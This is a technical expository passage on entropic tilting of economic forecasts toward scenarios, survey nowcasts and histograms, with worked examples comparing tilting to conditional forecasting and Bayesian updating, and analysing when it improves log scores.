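A single published number may be a mean or a median, and treating it as one rather than the other can change the tilted forecast a great deal. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tealbook, the briefing that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the central bank's policymakers. The Tealbook contains a main forecast and several alternative scenarios, most of which give only a point forecast for each variable. The paper builds a full distribution for each scenario by tilting the main forecast until its median equals the scenario's figure.

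In December 2007, the main forecast for growth in 2008 was 1.3 percent, with a 70 percent range from 0.1 to 2.5. A "credit crunch" scenario had growth of −0.4 percent. The main forecast gave about an 8 percent chance of growth that low or lower. To make −0.4 the median, tilting raised this chance to 50 percent by multiplying the weights of the draws at or below −0.4 by about six and nearly halving the weights of the others. The tilted distribution has a 15th percentile of −1.0 and an 85th of 2.0, so its median is 0.6 points from the lower percentile and 2.4 from the upper one. In the main forecast, both distances were 1.2.

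Treating −0.4 as a mean would have shifted the main forecast, which was close to normal, down with almost no change in shape, and its 85th percentile would have been about 0.8 instead of 2.0. The median version therefore keeps a substantial chance of fairly good growth in a credit-crunch scenario. Half of its probability still follows the shape of the main forecast, which the scenario was presumably meant to replace.

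Adrian and colleagues take skewed shapes and multiple peaks as a sign that the scenario describes an economy that is improbable under the main forecast. Scenarios closer to the main forecast did not produce these distortions. The researchers also tried fixing the 15th and 85th percentiles along with the median, keeping each as far from the median as it was in the main forecast. For the credit crunch, this put the three percentiles at −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9 and removed most of the skew. However, they had to assume these distances because the Tealbook gave no measure of uncertainty for the scenarios.

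### Survey histograms

The US SPF asks respondents for the probability that growth or inflation will fall in each of several ranges, and the European Central Bank and the Bank of England run similar surveys. Averaging the answers gives a histogram, which a forecaster can impose in the same way as a quantile. The multiplier for the draws in each range is the survey's probability for that range divided by the model's.

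Here is an invented survey applied to the normal forecast with a mean of 2 percent:

| Growth | Model | Survey | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0 to 2% | 40% | 45% | 1.125 |
| 2 to 4% | 40% | 25% | 0.625 |
| Above 4% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The mean falls to about 1.28 percent, and the density jumps at 0, 2 and 4 percent. The density just below zero is 2.2 times the density just above it, down from 3 times in the earlier example, because matching the survey also moves probability from strong growth to weak growth. The jumps occur where the survey's designers put the boundaries and have no economic meaning.

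Narrower ranges make the jumps smaller if the survey's probabilities change gradually from one range to the next. Tallman and West observe that, as the number of ranges grows, the constraints come closer to specifying the variable's whole distribution. In the limit, the survey replaces the model's forecast for that variable, and the model contributes only the links between this variable and everything else, including later quarters.

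If a range has zero probability in the survey, the model's draws there must get zero weight, which no finite tilting parameter can produce. If a range has some probability in the survey but contains no model draws, no set of weights can match the survey. Merging the range with its neighbour solves either problem but loses some detail. Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, used tilting to bring information from the European Central Bank's survey into a BVAR.

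### Bounds instead of exact targets

A forecaster may be confident only that the chance of a contraction is at least 25 percent. Tallman and West call tilting with such bounds relaxed entropic tilting. With one bound, the forecast stays the same if the baseline already satisfies it. Otherwise, the tilted distribution meets the bound exactly, because relative entropy rises as the target moves further from the baseline. If the baseline chance of a contraction is 10 percent, raising it to 25 percent gives a relative entropy of 0.092 and raising it to 30 percent gives 0.154, so "at least 25 percent" leads to the same forecast as "exactly 25 percent."

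Bounds are natural when the constraint describes something desirable. Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, use tilting to combine several forecasting models for a decision-maker, such as an investor choosing a portfolio. They tilt the combined forecast toward outcomes and models with a slightly higher expected score, such as the portfolio's return. An investor who sets a target return doesn't mind exceeding it, so the target is a lower bound.

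The same result does not always hold for several bounds at once, although they state that it does. Suppose a model's forecasts for unemployment this quarter and next are normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and have a correlation of 0.8. Outside information suggests that the mean should be at least 1 point higher this quarter and at least 0.2 points higher next quarter. Meeting both bounds exactly gives a relative entropy of 1. But raising only this quarter's mean by 1 point also raises next quarter's by 0.8, which satisfies both bounds with a relative entropy of 0.5. Exact targets would cut next quarter's increase from 0.8 to 0.2 points, although the outside information gives no reason to do so.

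The problem is visible in the tilting parameters, which are about 2.33 for this quarter and −1.67 for next quarter when both bounds are met exactly. The negative value means that the second constraint is pulling the forecast down, when the bound was only meant to stop it from being too low. Tallman and West derive the formula for this two-variable case and note that a parameter can be negative, but they do not connect this to their claim about bounds. In this example, dropping the second bound and solving again gives the right answer. With many bounds, a forecaster needs an optimiser that keeps the parameters for lower bounds nonnegative and sets them to zero where the bound has no effect.

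### Nearly exact values

At the other extreme, a forecaster may want an outcome to equal a particular value almost exactly. For example, a retailer's forecasts for individual stores may have to add up to a total that head office has already fixed. A mean constraint is too weak for this because it allows the total to vary widely around the target. The forecaster can add a variance constraint with a target close to zero. Another option is a probability constraint on a narrow band, which West (2020) proposed and tested in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*.

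The forecaster chooses a band around the required value and the small probability ε that the outcome may fall outside it. If the baseline probability of the band is p, the tilting parameter for draws inside it is

γ = log[(1 − ε)(1 − p) / (εp)].

This is the quantile formula with only two regions, inside and outside the band. West applied it to two positively related quantities with medians of 7 and 14, and required a 99.9 percent probability that their sum would fall within 0.5 percent of 14.7, well below what the model predicted. Of the million draws, 0.56 percent fell inside this band. The tilting parameter is therefore about 12, and a draw inside the band gets roughly 177,000 times as much weight as one outside.

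With weights this unequal, tilting does nearly the same thing as discarding every draw outside the band. West compared tilting with that procedure, and the medians of the two quantities agreed to two decimal places. The effective sample size was 0.56 percent of the original, the same as the share of draws inside the band. That left the equivalent of about 5,600 draws from the original million, but starting with 5,000 would have left only about 28.

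## How does a change to one forecast reach later periods and other variables?

Because each draw is a complete path, tilting toward a nowcast for current growth also changes the forecasts for next year's unemployment and interest rates. The size of these changes depends on how closely current growth moves with those variables across the model's draws.

### What stays the same

Let x be the quantity that the constraint concerns, such as current-quarter growth, and let z be everything else in a draw. The baseline density is the product of two parts, the density of x and the density of z for a given x:

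p(x) p(z | x).

Tilting multiplies the joint forecast density p(x)p(y | x) by exp(γg(x)) and a constant, where x is the variable being adjusted, such as current growth, and y is everything else, such as later unemployment. This factor depends only on x, so tilting changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Two equally weighted draws with the same current growth still have equal weights after tilting, even if their later unemployment differs.

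In the earlier example, the forecaster raises the chance of a contraction from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose that unemployment rises over the following year in 80 percent of the draws with a contraction and in 30 percent of the others. The baseline chance of rising unemployment is 0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 30, or 35 percent. Tilting leaves the 80 and 30 percent unchanged but gives the contraction draws more weight, so the chance rises to 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 30, or 42.5 percent.

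This calculation is called Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It applies to evidence that changes the probability of an event without making the event certain. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) derives the rule by minimising relative entropy while requiring one quantity to have a particular distribution. A mean constraint needs an extra step because many distributions of growth have the same mean. Tilting first selects one of these distributions, and Jeffrey's rule then determines the rest of the forecast.

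The rule is reliable only if the 80 and 30 percent still hold. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) argues against treating the rule as a mere by-product of minimising relative entropy, because doing so hides this assumption. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) compares the rule with a fuller analysis that also models how the information arose, and finds that the two agree only in rather special situations. For example, if survey respondents cut their growth nowcasts because several banks have failed, what they know about credit is relevant to next year's unemployment even after accounting for growth. The 80 percent may then be too low, and a constraint on growth alone will not correct it.

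Tilting also changes the shape of a distribution but preserves its support, the set of possible values, as *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) notes. A forecast for a proportion therefore stays between 0 and 1. Similarly, if no draw combines a deep contraction with rising interest rates, the tilted forecast will give that combination no probability.

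### The coefficients get new weights too

Tilting changes the distribution of the model's coefficients, even though nobody re-estimates the model. Different draws have different coefficients, so reweighting the draws also reweights the coefficients.

Suppose that a model's long-run average growth is either 1 or 3 percent, with equal probability, and that each quarter adds an independent normal shock with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean forecast is 2 percent. Tilting this quarter's mean to 1 percent raises the probability of the lower average from 50 to 65 percent. This accounts for 0.3 points of the one-point cut, and a lower expected shock accounts for the other 0.7. The mean forecast for next quarter also falls by 0.3 points, even though the shocks are independent, because both quarters share the same long-run average.

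Robertson and colleagues interpret the weights as a change of prior. On this reading, the tilted forecast is what the same model and data would have produced if the forecaster had started with beliefs that favoured coefficients consistent with the constraint. The forecaster can then also use the weights to revise the coefficient estimates. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior generally depends on the data, which is unusual because a prior is supposed to be set before seeing the data. They also suggest reading the constraint as information that arrived after the sample ended, and the tilted forecast as an update.

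The second reading seems more natural for a nowcast. In the example, a new prior on average growth explains only 0.3 points of the cut, and the rest requires different beliefs about this quarter's shock. Ganics and Odendahl similarly argue that, if the model is correct, survey information can improve its forecasts only if the respondents had a better idea of which shocks were driving the economy.

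### How far a revision spreads

When the baseline is normal, simple formulas give the effect on other forecasts. Robertson and colleagues worked out the case of two variables, and Krueger and colleagues extended it to several quarters. Let current growth x have baseline mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and let a later outcome z have mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². If their correlation is ρ, then

z = μ₂ + b(x − μ₁) + e, with b = ρσ₂/σ₁,

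where e is a remainder that is independent of x. Tilting changes the distribution of x but not the slope b or the distribution of e. If the tilted mean and variance of x are m₁ and v₁, those of z are therefore

m₂ = μ₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(m₁ − μ₁)

v₂ = σ₂²[1 − ρ²(1 − v₁/σ₁²)].

The mean of z moves in proportion to the revision in the mean of x. The variance of z falls only if the forecaster also imposes a smaller variance on x, because a mean constraint alone leaves the variance of x unchanged (v₁ = σ₁²).

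Krueger and colleagues report that, for the end of 2008, their model's correlation between one quarter and the next was 0.20 for growth and 0.76 for unemployment. The table shows the formulas' results for these two values.

| | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between this quarter and next | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Rise in next quarter's mean if the nowcast is one standard deviation higher | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.76 standard deviations |
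| Share of next quarter's variance left after halving the nowcast variance | 98% | 71% |
| Share left if the current quarter were known exactly | 96% | 42% |
| Correlation after halving the nowcast variance | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Even perfect knowledge of current growth would remove only 4 percent of the variance of next quarter's growth. This is one reason nowcasts improve unemployment forecasts further ahead than they improve growth forecasts. Tilting can also change correlations, as the last row shows. The slope b stays the same, but a narrower range of current outcomes explains less of the variation in later ones.

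In the draws for 2008, tilting revised the unemployment forecast for a year later almost as much as the nowcast, while the growth forecast for a year later changed little. The unemployment revision can stay large because the formula for m₂ contains both the correlation, which usually weakens with distance, and σ₂, which grows with the horizon. In a random walk, where each quarter's value is the last one plus an independent shock of constant variance, the correlation with the current quarter is 0.71 one quarter later and 0.45 four quarters later. The standard deviation rises just enough to offset this decline, so a one-point revision to the current quarter changes the forecast for every later quarter by one point.

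Revisions can also spread backward in time. In the online appendix to *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy*, Tallman and Zaman (2018) explain that a constraint on growth six quarters ahead can change the forecasts of all variables in the five quarters before it as well as in those after it. The same formulas apply, with x as the distant quarter and z as an earlier one.

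A constraint on a whole year works in a similar way. The European Central Bank's survey asks about growth over a year, so Ganics and Odendahl calculated annual growth in each draw and tilted that, instead of splitting the survey's distribution into quarters. Annual growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and tilting divides a revision among the quarters according to how strongly each one varies with the sum. Suppose the quarters are independent, with standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Cutting the expected sum by one point then lowers each of the first two quarters by 0.1 and each of the last two, which are more uncertain, by 0.4.

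These formulas are exact only for normal forecasts, in which the spread of z is the same whatever the value of x. West points out that this is not true of the multivariate t-distribution, which has fatter tails. Fixing one quantity far from its expected value then makes the others more uncertain. With five degrees of freedom, which gives quite fat tails, fixing one quantity three scale units from the centre makes the spread of the others about 1.7 times as wide as fixing it at the centre. Stochastic volatility can have the same effect. A deep contraction is more likely in draws with large shocks, and if volatility persists, the later quarters of those draws are more variable too. Reweighting the draws automatically accounts for this extra spread, which the normal formulas leave out.

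### One variable at a time or all together?

A forecaster with nowcasts for growth, inflation, unemployment and the interest rate can tilt to them separately or jointly. Separate tilting imposes each variable's constraint on its own, which produces four sets of weights. Each variable is then forecast with its own set. Joint tilting imposes all the constraints at once and produces a single set of weights.

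Krueger and colleagues consider joint tilting preferable in principle. It gives one forecast that reflects all the nowcasts and the historical relationships among the variables. With separate tilting, the same draw has four different weights, so there is no single probability that, for example, unemployment and inflation both rise.

The joint forecast must be at least as far from the baseline as any of the separate ones. Weights that meet all four requirements also meet each one individually, so joint tilting chooses from a smaller set of weights and cannot find any closer to the baseline than separate tilting does. The joint forecast and a separate one are equally far from the baseline only if the separate one also meets the other requirements.

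Suppose that the forecasts for growth and unemployment are normal with a correlation of −0.5. Tilting to a growth nowcast one standard deviation below the model's forecast gives a relative entropy of 0.5, and so does tilting to an unemployment nowcast one standard deviation above the model's forecast. Tilting to both gives 0.67 rather than 1, because the lower growth nowcast already raises the unemployment forecast by half a standard deviation, and the unemployment nowcast has to raise it by only another half.

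If the unemployment nowcast is instead one standard deviation below the model's forecast, the joint relative entropy is 2. Few of the model's draws combine weak growth with low unemployment, so tilting has to put much more weight on those few. The forecaster can therefore take a large gap between the joint and separate figures as a sign that the nowcasts fit together poorly under the model.

For the end of 2008, Krueger and colleagues tilted a model's forecasts to the means and variances of the US SPF nowcasts. Tilting all four variables together moved the forecasts furthest from the baseline, followed by tilting growth, unemployment, the Treasury bill rate and inflation alone, in that order. Relative entropy, which measures this distance, was about 1.5 higher for joint tilting than for growth alone and 4 higher than for inflation alone. Inflation needed little adjustment because the model's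 forecast of 2.74 percent was close to the survey's 2.6. Under joint tilting, ten of the 5,000 draws held 55 percent of the weight.

Separate tilting is useful when no joint distribution is available. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* deals with series that add up to totals. When there is a formula for the tilted distribution, the paper allows tilting in sequence, with the forecast for each total built from the forecasts of its parts. Otherwise, it recommends tilting each series independently.

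### When the model's correlations are out of date

Spillovers depend on relationships the model estimated from past data. If those relationships have changed, an accurate nowcast for one variable can worsen the forecast for another.

Suppose a one-point fall in unemployment went with a 0.5-point rise in inflation in the estimation data, but now goes with a rise of only 0.1 points. A correct nowcast puts unemployment one point below the model's forecast. Tilting to it raises the inflation forecast by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, leaving it 0.4 points too high on average. Without tilting, it would have been only 0.1 points too low. More generally, if the nowcast is right and the baseline is otherwise unbiased, the spillover improves the point forecast, even if the model's slope is outdated, as long as that slope has the correct sign and is less than twice as steep as the true one.

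Tilting can also get the variance wrong. If the correlation between this quarter and next has fallen from 0.76 to 0.20, halving the nowcast variance should leave 98 percent of next quarter's variance, but tilting will leave only 71 percent, making the forecast distribution too narrow.

Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Ganics and Odendahl found that tilting growth toward the European Central Bank's survey also improved forecasts of unemployment and a short-term interest rate, which suggests that the model's links between these variables were useful. However, tilting unemployment alone made forecasts slightly worse for inflation and for growth at longer horizons. Krueger and colleagues found little overall difference in accuracy between joint and separate tilting, with a notable exception when they used nowcasts from specialised models instead of the survey. For growth two quarters after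 the current one, the RMSE was 2.66 without tilting, 2.58 when they tilted growth alone and 2.76 when they tilted the means of all four variables. The other three nowcasts may have affected growth through unreliable correlations, but heavy reliance on a few draws could also explain the deterioration, which was not statistically significant.

Even a stable correlation can mislead, because it does not identify causes. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramirez (2021), in *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs*, describe a choice between specifying a full causal model and relying on correlations that leave the causes unspecified. Interest rates, for example, may be lower than expected because the economy is weak or because the central bank has decided to stimulate it. If most low-rate draws contain a recession, tilting toward a lower rate will raise the unemployment forecast. That increase may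 be wrong if the lower rate comes from a deliberate stimulus.

A forecaster who knows the reason for a change can add it as a constraint, for instance by fixing expected growth as well as the interest rate. Tilting each variable separately is cruder, since it blocks spillovers between variables but not from one quarter to the next. Re-estimating the model on recent data deals with the problem more directly, but the shorter sample makes the new correlations less precise. Tallman and Zaman, citing evidence of a break in the relationships among economic variables, also tried a version of their model that used only data from 1985 onward.

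## How does tilting differ from other ways of using outside information?

Krueger and colleagues reviewed the ways economists bring nowcasts into forecasting models and found no standard method. The methods differ mainly in whether the forecaster treats the outside figure as the truth, a noisy measurement, a prior belief or a competing forecast.

### The main alternatives

The simplest method is to treat the nowcast as data. At the end of 2008, a forecaster could have entered the survey's −2.94 percent as if it were the official growth figure and run the model forward from the next quarter. Krueger and colleagues cite Faust and Wright, who did this with forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and later with the US SPF. This method leaves no uncertainty about the current quarter, even though the survey's figure turned out to be far too high. The forecast distributions for later quarters are therefore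 too narrow as well.

Conditional forecasting assumes a path for one variable and forecasts the others given that path. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984) used it with BVARs, and Waggoner and Zha (1999) showed how to simulate the whole forecast distribution. An exact ("hard") condition fixes the variable at one value in every draw. A loose ("soft") condition requires it to fall within a range or follow a stated distribution. For a range, Waggoner and Zha simulate the model as usual and discard the draws that fall outside it.

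A forecaster can also treat the nowcast as a noisy observation and use the Kalman filter. This algorithm revises a model's estimates as each new measurement arrives, giving more weight to reliable measurements. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2013) did this with the Blue Chip survey's forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates. The forecaster has to specify how large the survey's errors tend to be.

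Mixed-frequency models combine monthly and quarterly data, so they don't need a separate nowcast. The October employment report affects the GDP forecast directly, and the data determine how much weight it gets. But these models leave out the judgment of survey respondents, who also read news that isn't in any data series.

A forecaster can also use the survey when estimating the model. If respondents expect inflation to average 2 percent in the long run, the forecaster can centre the prior for the model's long-run average on 2 and let the data move the estimate from there. This works better for long-run expectations than for nowcasts, since one quarter's growth provides little information about a model's coefficients.

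Pooling takes a weighted average of whole forecast distributions. Suppose a model's forecast for growth is normal with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2, and a survey's is normal with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Pooling them with equal weights gives a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is larger than either forecast's because their means differ. Krueger and colleagues point out that pooling requires distributions for the same quantity. A nowcast covers only the current quarter and often consists of just a mean and a variance, while their BVAR forecasts five quarters jointly.

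### When tilting and conditional forecasting agree

If the forecaster imposes a mean of t and a variance of zero, growth is certain to equal t. Tilting leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged for any given value of growth, so the result is the model's forecast given growth of t, the same as an exact conditional forecast. When the baseline is normal, setting the nowcast variance to zero turns the earlier formulas for a later outcome into the textbook ones for one normal variable given another. Krueger and colleagues note that, in this case, treating the nowcast as data also gives the same answer. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues proved more generally that, for normal forecasts, a conditional forecast with a stated mean and variance is the same as tilting to that mean and variance.

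The methods differ when the forecast isn't normal, since tilting then preserves features such as skewness and fat tails that the normal formulas ignore. They can also differ in how they treat the model's coefficients. Recall the model whose long-run average growth is either 1 or 3 percent, with equal probability, and whose quarterly shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5. The nowcast for this quarter is 1 percent. The forecast for next quarter depends on the method:

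| Method | Probability that the long-run average is 1% | Mean forecast for next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact condition, coefficients left alone | 50% | 2.0% |
| Tilting to a mean of 1% | 65% | 1.7% |
| Nowcast treated as data, coefficients updated | 71% | 1.6% |

For convenience, forecasters often make conditional forecasts by estimating the model once and then imposing the condition separately for each draw of the coefficients. For normal distributions, the formulas for tilting and conditioning are the same only if the coefficients stay fixed, which they do not when the forecaster tilts the full set of draws.

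### Conditional forecasts in large models

Conditional forecasting has become much faster. Discarding the draws that violate the conditions is wasteful when there are many conditions. If 40 percent of draws satisfy a range in any one quarter and the quarters are independent, only about one draw in 1,500 satisfies it for eight quarters in a row. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints*, instead draw directly from a distribution that satisfies the ranges. For a small model with a single range condition, Waggoner and Zha's method took 80 minutes to produce in-sample forecasts and 459 minutes to produce out-of-sample forecasts, while the new method took one or two minutes. The paper also applies the new method to a BVAR with 31 variables, imposing the paths for inflation, unemployment and the ten-year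 Treasury rate from the Federal Reserve's 2020 stress tests.

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, developed an algorithm whose computing time depends mostly on the number of conditions and rises only in proportion to the size of the model. In the largest models with few conditions, it was up to 20 times as fast as the method of Chan and colleagues, but the older method was usually faster when conditions covered 80 percent of the forecasts.

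One study used a 37-variable model to examine oil prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. When the study imposed only a path for the oil price, the model attributed part of the rise to strong demand, as in much of the historical data, and growth at first came out above the ordinary forecast. When the study required oil price shocks alone to produce the same path, growth slowed and inflation rose, but this needed an initial shock of about six standard deviations. Tilting toward the oil price path alone would also attribute part of the rise to strong demand.

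The application also shows an advantage of formulas over reweighting. Even the mildest scenario, with no restriction on the causes, had a relative entropy of about 6.5. If a normal forecast moves that far without changing width, a million reweighted draws are only about as informative as two equally weighted ones. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer avoid this by drawing directly from the new distribution, which they can do because their model is normal once its coefficients are known.

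### Is a nowcast a requirement or evidence?

The main conceptual objection to tilting is that it makes the forecast match the outside figure, however unreliable the source. A Bayesian would normally treat a survey nowcast as evidence, using a likelihood that gives the probability of seeing that nowcast for each possible value of growth. The updated forecast then lies between the model's forecast and the nowcast, closer to the more reliable one.

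Take the model from the pooling example, with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2, and a survey nowcast of −1 percent. If the survey's errors are independent of the model's and have variance v, the Bayesian mean is

2 + [4 / (4 + v)] × (−1 − 2),

and the Bayesian variance is 4v/(4 + v). Tilting to the survey's mean and variance gives a mean of −1 and a variance of v.

| Standard deviation of survey error | Bayesian mean | Bayesian standard deviation | Tilted mean | Tilted standard deviation |
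|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −1 | 4 |

The methods agree only when the survey is perfect. In the last row, the survey is so unreliable that the Bayesian forecast barely moves, while the tilted forecast is still centred on −1 and is twice as wide as the model's own forecast. A variance constraint therefore lets the survey's reliability affect the width of the tilted forecast but not its centre.

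Bayesian updating and tilting both reweight the same draws. With a survey standard deviation of 1, Bayesian updating multiplies the weight of a draw with growth y by the likelihood, exp(−(y + 1)²/2). Tilting multiplies it by the ratio of the survey's density to the model's density at y, which replaces the model's distribution for current growth with the survey's. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer describe the Bayesian alternative as "combining rather than replacing" the model's forecast.

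Which is better depends on what the survey respondents already know. The calculation above assumes that the survey figure is true growth plus an unrelated error, which economists call noise. Noise is a reason to move the forecast only part of the way towards the survey figure. But respondents may already have used everything in the model's data, along with more recent news. Their forecast error then could not have been predicted from either source, so the model adds no information about the current quarter. A Bayesian who knew this would also centre the forecast on the survey figure, with the survey's variance.

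The correlation between the model's errors and the survey's errors can measure how much their information overlaps. With standard deviations of 2 for the model and 1 for the survey, the best weight on the survey is 80 percent if the errors are uncorrelated and 100 percent if their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, a Bayesian who wrongly assumed no correlation would report a variance of 0.8 when the true figure was 1.12, while tilting to the survey would give the correct variance of 1. *Bayesian Spatial Predictive Synthesis*, a 2022 paper on combining forecasts across locations, notes that overlapping information makes straightforward Bayesian updating difficult.

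West gives a different defence of tilting in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*. Ordinary conditioning assumes that the imposed value is a random outcome of the process the model describes. Often it is not, because a manager chose the value to explore a "what-if" question or took it from another model. West argues that adopting such a value is an intervention, so working out what should follow from it is a decision problem, and tilting is one way to solve it.

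West's argument is convincing for scenarios and for sales forecasts that have to add up to a fixed total. A forecaster doesn't need to judge how reliable a "what-if" assumption is. The argument is less convincing for nowcasts, because survey respondents are trying to predict the same growth figure as the model, and their accuracy can be judged from their past errors. Clark and Mertens (2025), in *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms*, apply West's distinction to surveys, arguing that respondents' judgments come from outside the model. But a Bayesian could reply that most evidence comes from outside a model until someone specifies a likelihood for it. West's argument covers what to do once a forecaster has decided to adopt the survey figure, but that decision still depends on the figure's accuracy.

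A forecaster can also combine the approaches by calculating the Bayesian mean and variance for current growth and then tilting the draws to match them. In the example, the target mean would be −0.4 and the target variance 0.8. For normal forecasts, this gives the same results for later quarters and other variables as a full Bayesian update, provided that the nowcast contains no information about them beyond what it contains about current growth.

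West (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified*, goes further and presents ordinary Bayesian updating as a special case of tilting. Here the constraint concerns the expected logarithm of the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is proportional to

baseline density × likelihood^τ,

where τ is the tilting parameter. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian answer. West says that this happens when the target equals its expected value under the initial distribution, which appears to be a slip, since the initial distribution already meets that target and tilting would leave it unchanged. The target has to be the value under the updated distribution. In the example, this means requiring an expected squared distance of 1.16 between growth and the survey figure, compared with 13 under the model. A forecaster would normally find the number 1.16 only by doing the Bayesian update first, so the result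 connects the two methods mathematically without settling which to use.

### Combining models with a decision in mind

Bayesian predictive synthesis applies the evidence view to whole forecast distributions. The forecaster treats each distribution as information and specifies a synthesis function that links the forecasts to the outcome, such as a regression of the outcome on values drawn from each forecast. According to *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions* (2018), the method can account for the forecasts' biases, accuracy and dependence on one another, and it includes many pooling methods as special cases. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) applies it to surveys of inflation forecasts. The method addresses the dispute directly, but the forecaster needs either a history of forecasts and outcomes or strong prior beliefs about how they are related.

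Tallman and West's Bayesian predictive decision synthesis adds tilting to this framework. The forecaster starts with several models and a probability for each, usually based on past performance. Each model recommends a decision, such as a portfolio, and a score measures how good that decision would be under each possible outcome. Tilting toward a slightly higher expected score gives more weight to high-scoring outcomes within each model and to models with high expected scores.

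Suppose two models are equally probable and each recommends a portfolio. Each model's forecast of its own portfolio's return is normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the mean is 1 percent for the first model and 2 percent for the second. The expected return is therefore 1.5 percent, and the investor sets a target of 1.6 percent. Tilting to that target, with a tilting parameter of about 0.024, raises the second model's probability only from 50 to 50.6 percent, which contributes less than 0.01 percentage points of the increase. The remaining 0.09 or so comes from raising both models' mean forecasts for their own portfolios.

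Tallman and West recommend aiming for small increases in return, partly because an investor's wish for a higher return is not evidence that markets will provide one. They rely on the initial probabilities to limit the influence of ambitious models that have performed poorly. They also include a fallback model with a wide forecast, in case all the others are wrong. Its probability rises when the other models predict badly, which serves as a warning. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their probabilities alone, is the special case with no tilting and no fallback.

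Tilting sets a target for the expected score and minimises relative entropy. The forecaster can instead set a limit on relative entropy and maximise the expected score, which leads to the same solution when there is only one score. Tallman and West prefer to set a target because an investor can judge an extra 0.1 percent of return more easily than a limit on relative entropy.

Later work applies the method to repeated decisions. *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios* (2024) weights models by both the past and expected results of their portfolios. In monetary policy, the central bank's decision also affects the outcomes, so each policy under consideration needs its own forecast and tilting parameters. West reports that researchers studying this problem also allowed targets below the current expected score. Tilting then gives more weight to bad outcomes, which lets a policymaker check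 how a decision would perform under a more pessimistic forecast.

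## When does tilting make a forecast better, and when worse?

Tilting makes a forecast match its target, but improves its accuracy only if the target is good enough. For the log score, a short formula gives how good the target has to be.

### The expected gain in log score

Tilting multiplies the baseline density at an outcome y by exp(γg(y) − c), where c is a constant, so it changes the log score by γg(y) − c. With a target of t, the average change under the tilted distribution is γt − c, the relative entropy of the tilt. Call it K. But outcomes come from the true distribution, not the tilted one. If the true average of g is m, the expected change in the log score is

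γm − c = K + γ(m − t).

The second term is the tilting parameter times the error in the target. If the target is correct, this term is zero and the expected gain is K. Since K is never negative, a correct constraint cannot lower the expected log score. This is the central theorem of *Theory-coherent forecasting* (Giacomini and Ragusa, 2014). The splitting identity from Csiszar's geometry gives the same result.

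In the five-draw example with a target mean of 2.5, γ was 0.257 and K was 0.063. If the true mean is 2.5, tilting raises the expected log score by 0.063. If the true mean is 3, the gain is about 0.19, because the target moved the forecast mean in the right direction, though not far enough. If it is 2.2, tilting lowers the expected score by about 0.014. Tilting breaks even at a true mean of about 2.25, roughly halfway between the baseline mean and the target.

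The formula also works for a single quarter, with the actual outcome in place of m. At the end of 2008, the tilting parameter for the survey's nowcast was −0.39, and growth was 3.61 points below the target. The second term is therefore 1.41. Since K cannot be negative, tilting the mean raised the log score for growth by at least that much. It made the density at the actual outcome at least four times as high, even though the nowcast was badly wrong.

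### The normal case

If the baseline is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then γ = t and K = t²/2. The expected gain becomes

tm − t²/2 = [m² − (m − t)²] / 2.

The first square is the squared error of the baseline mean and the second is the squared error of the target. Tilting therefore helps exactly when the target is closer to the true mean than the baseline mean is. The table shows the gain for several targets when the true mean is 1.

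| Target | Relative entropy K | γ × error in target | Expected gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −6 | −1.5 |

The baseline has to be normal for this to hold, but the true distribution can have any shape, because the formula depends on it only through its mean.

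For other baselines, the expected gain with one constraint is a concave function of γ that equals zero at γ = 0 and peaks at the γ that produces the correct target. Any target between the baseline value and the truth therefore helps. How far a target can overshoot the truth and still help depends on the baseline. With a Poisson baseline of mean 4 and a true mean of 9, tilting improves the expected log score for targets up to about 17, but improves the squared error of the mean only for targets up to 14.

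*Updating Density Estimates using Conditional Information Projection* (Arvanitis, McGee and Post, 2025) shows that when the constraints are bounds, a slightly false condition can still improve the forecast. With one condition, the forecast improves if K exceeds the size of the tilting parameter times the violation. The paper also states that a true condition yields a gain of exactly K, but with bounds this holds only if the truth lies exactly on the bound, and the gain can otherwise be larger. For example, if a normal baseline has mean 0 and variance 1, the bound says the mean is at least 1, and the true mean is 2, then K is 0.5 but the gain is 1.5.

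### What the result leaves out

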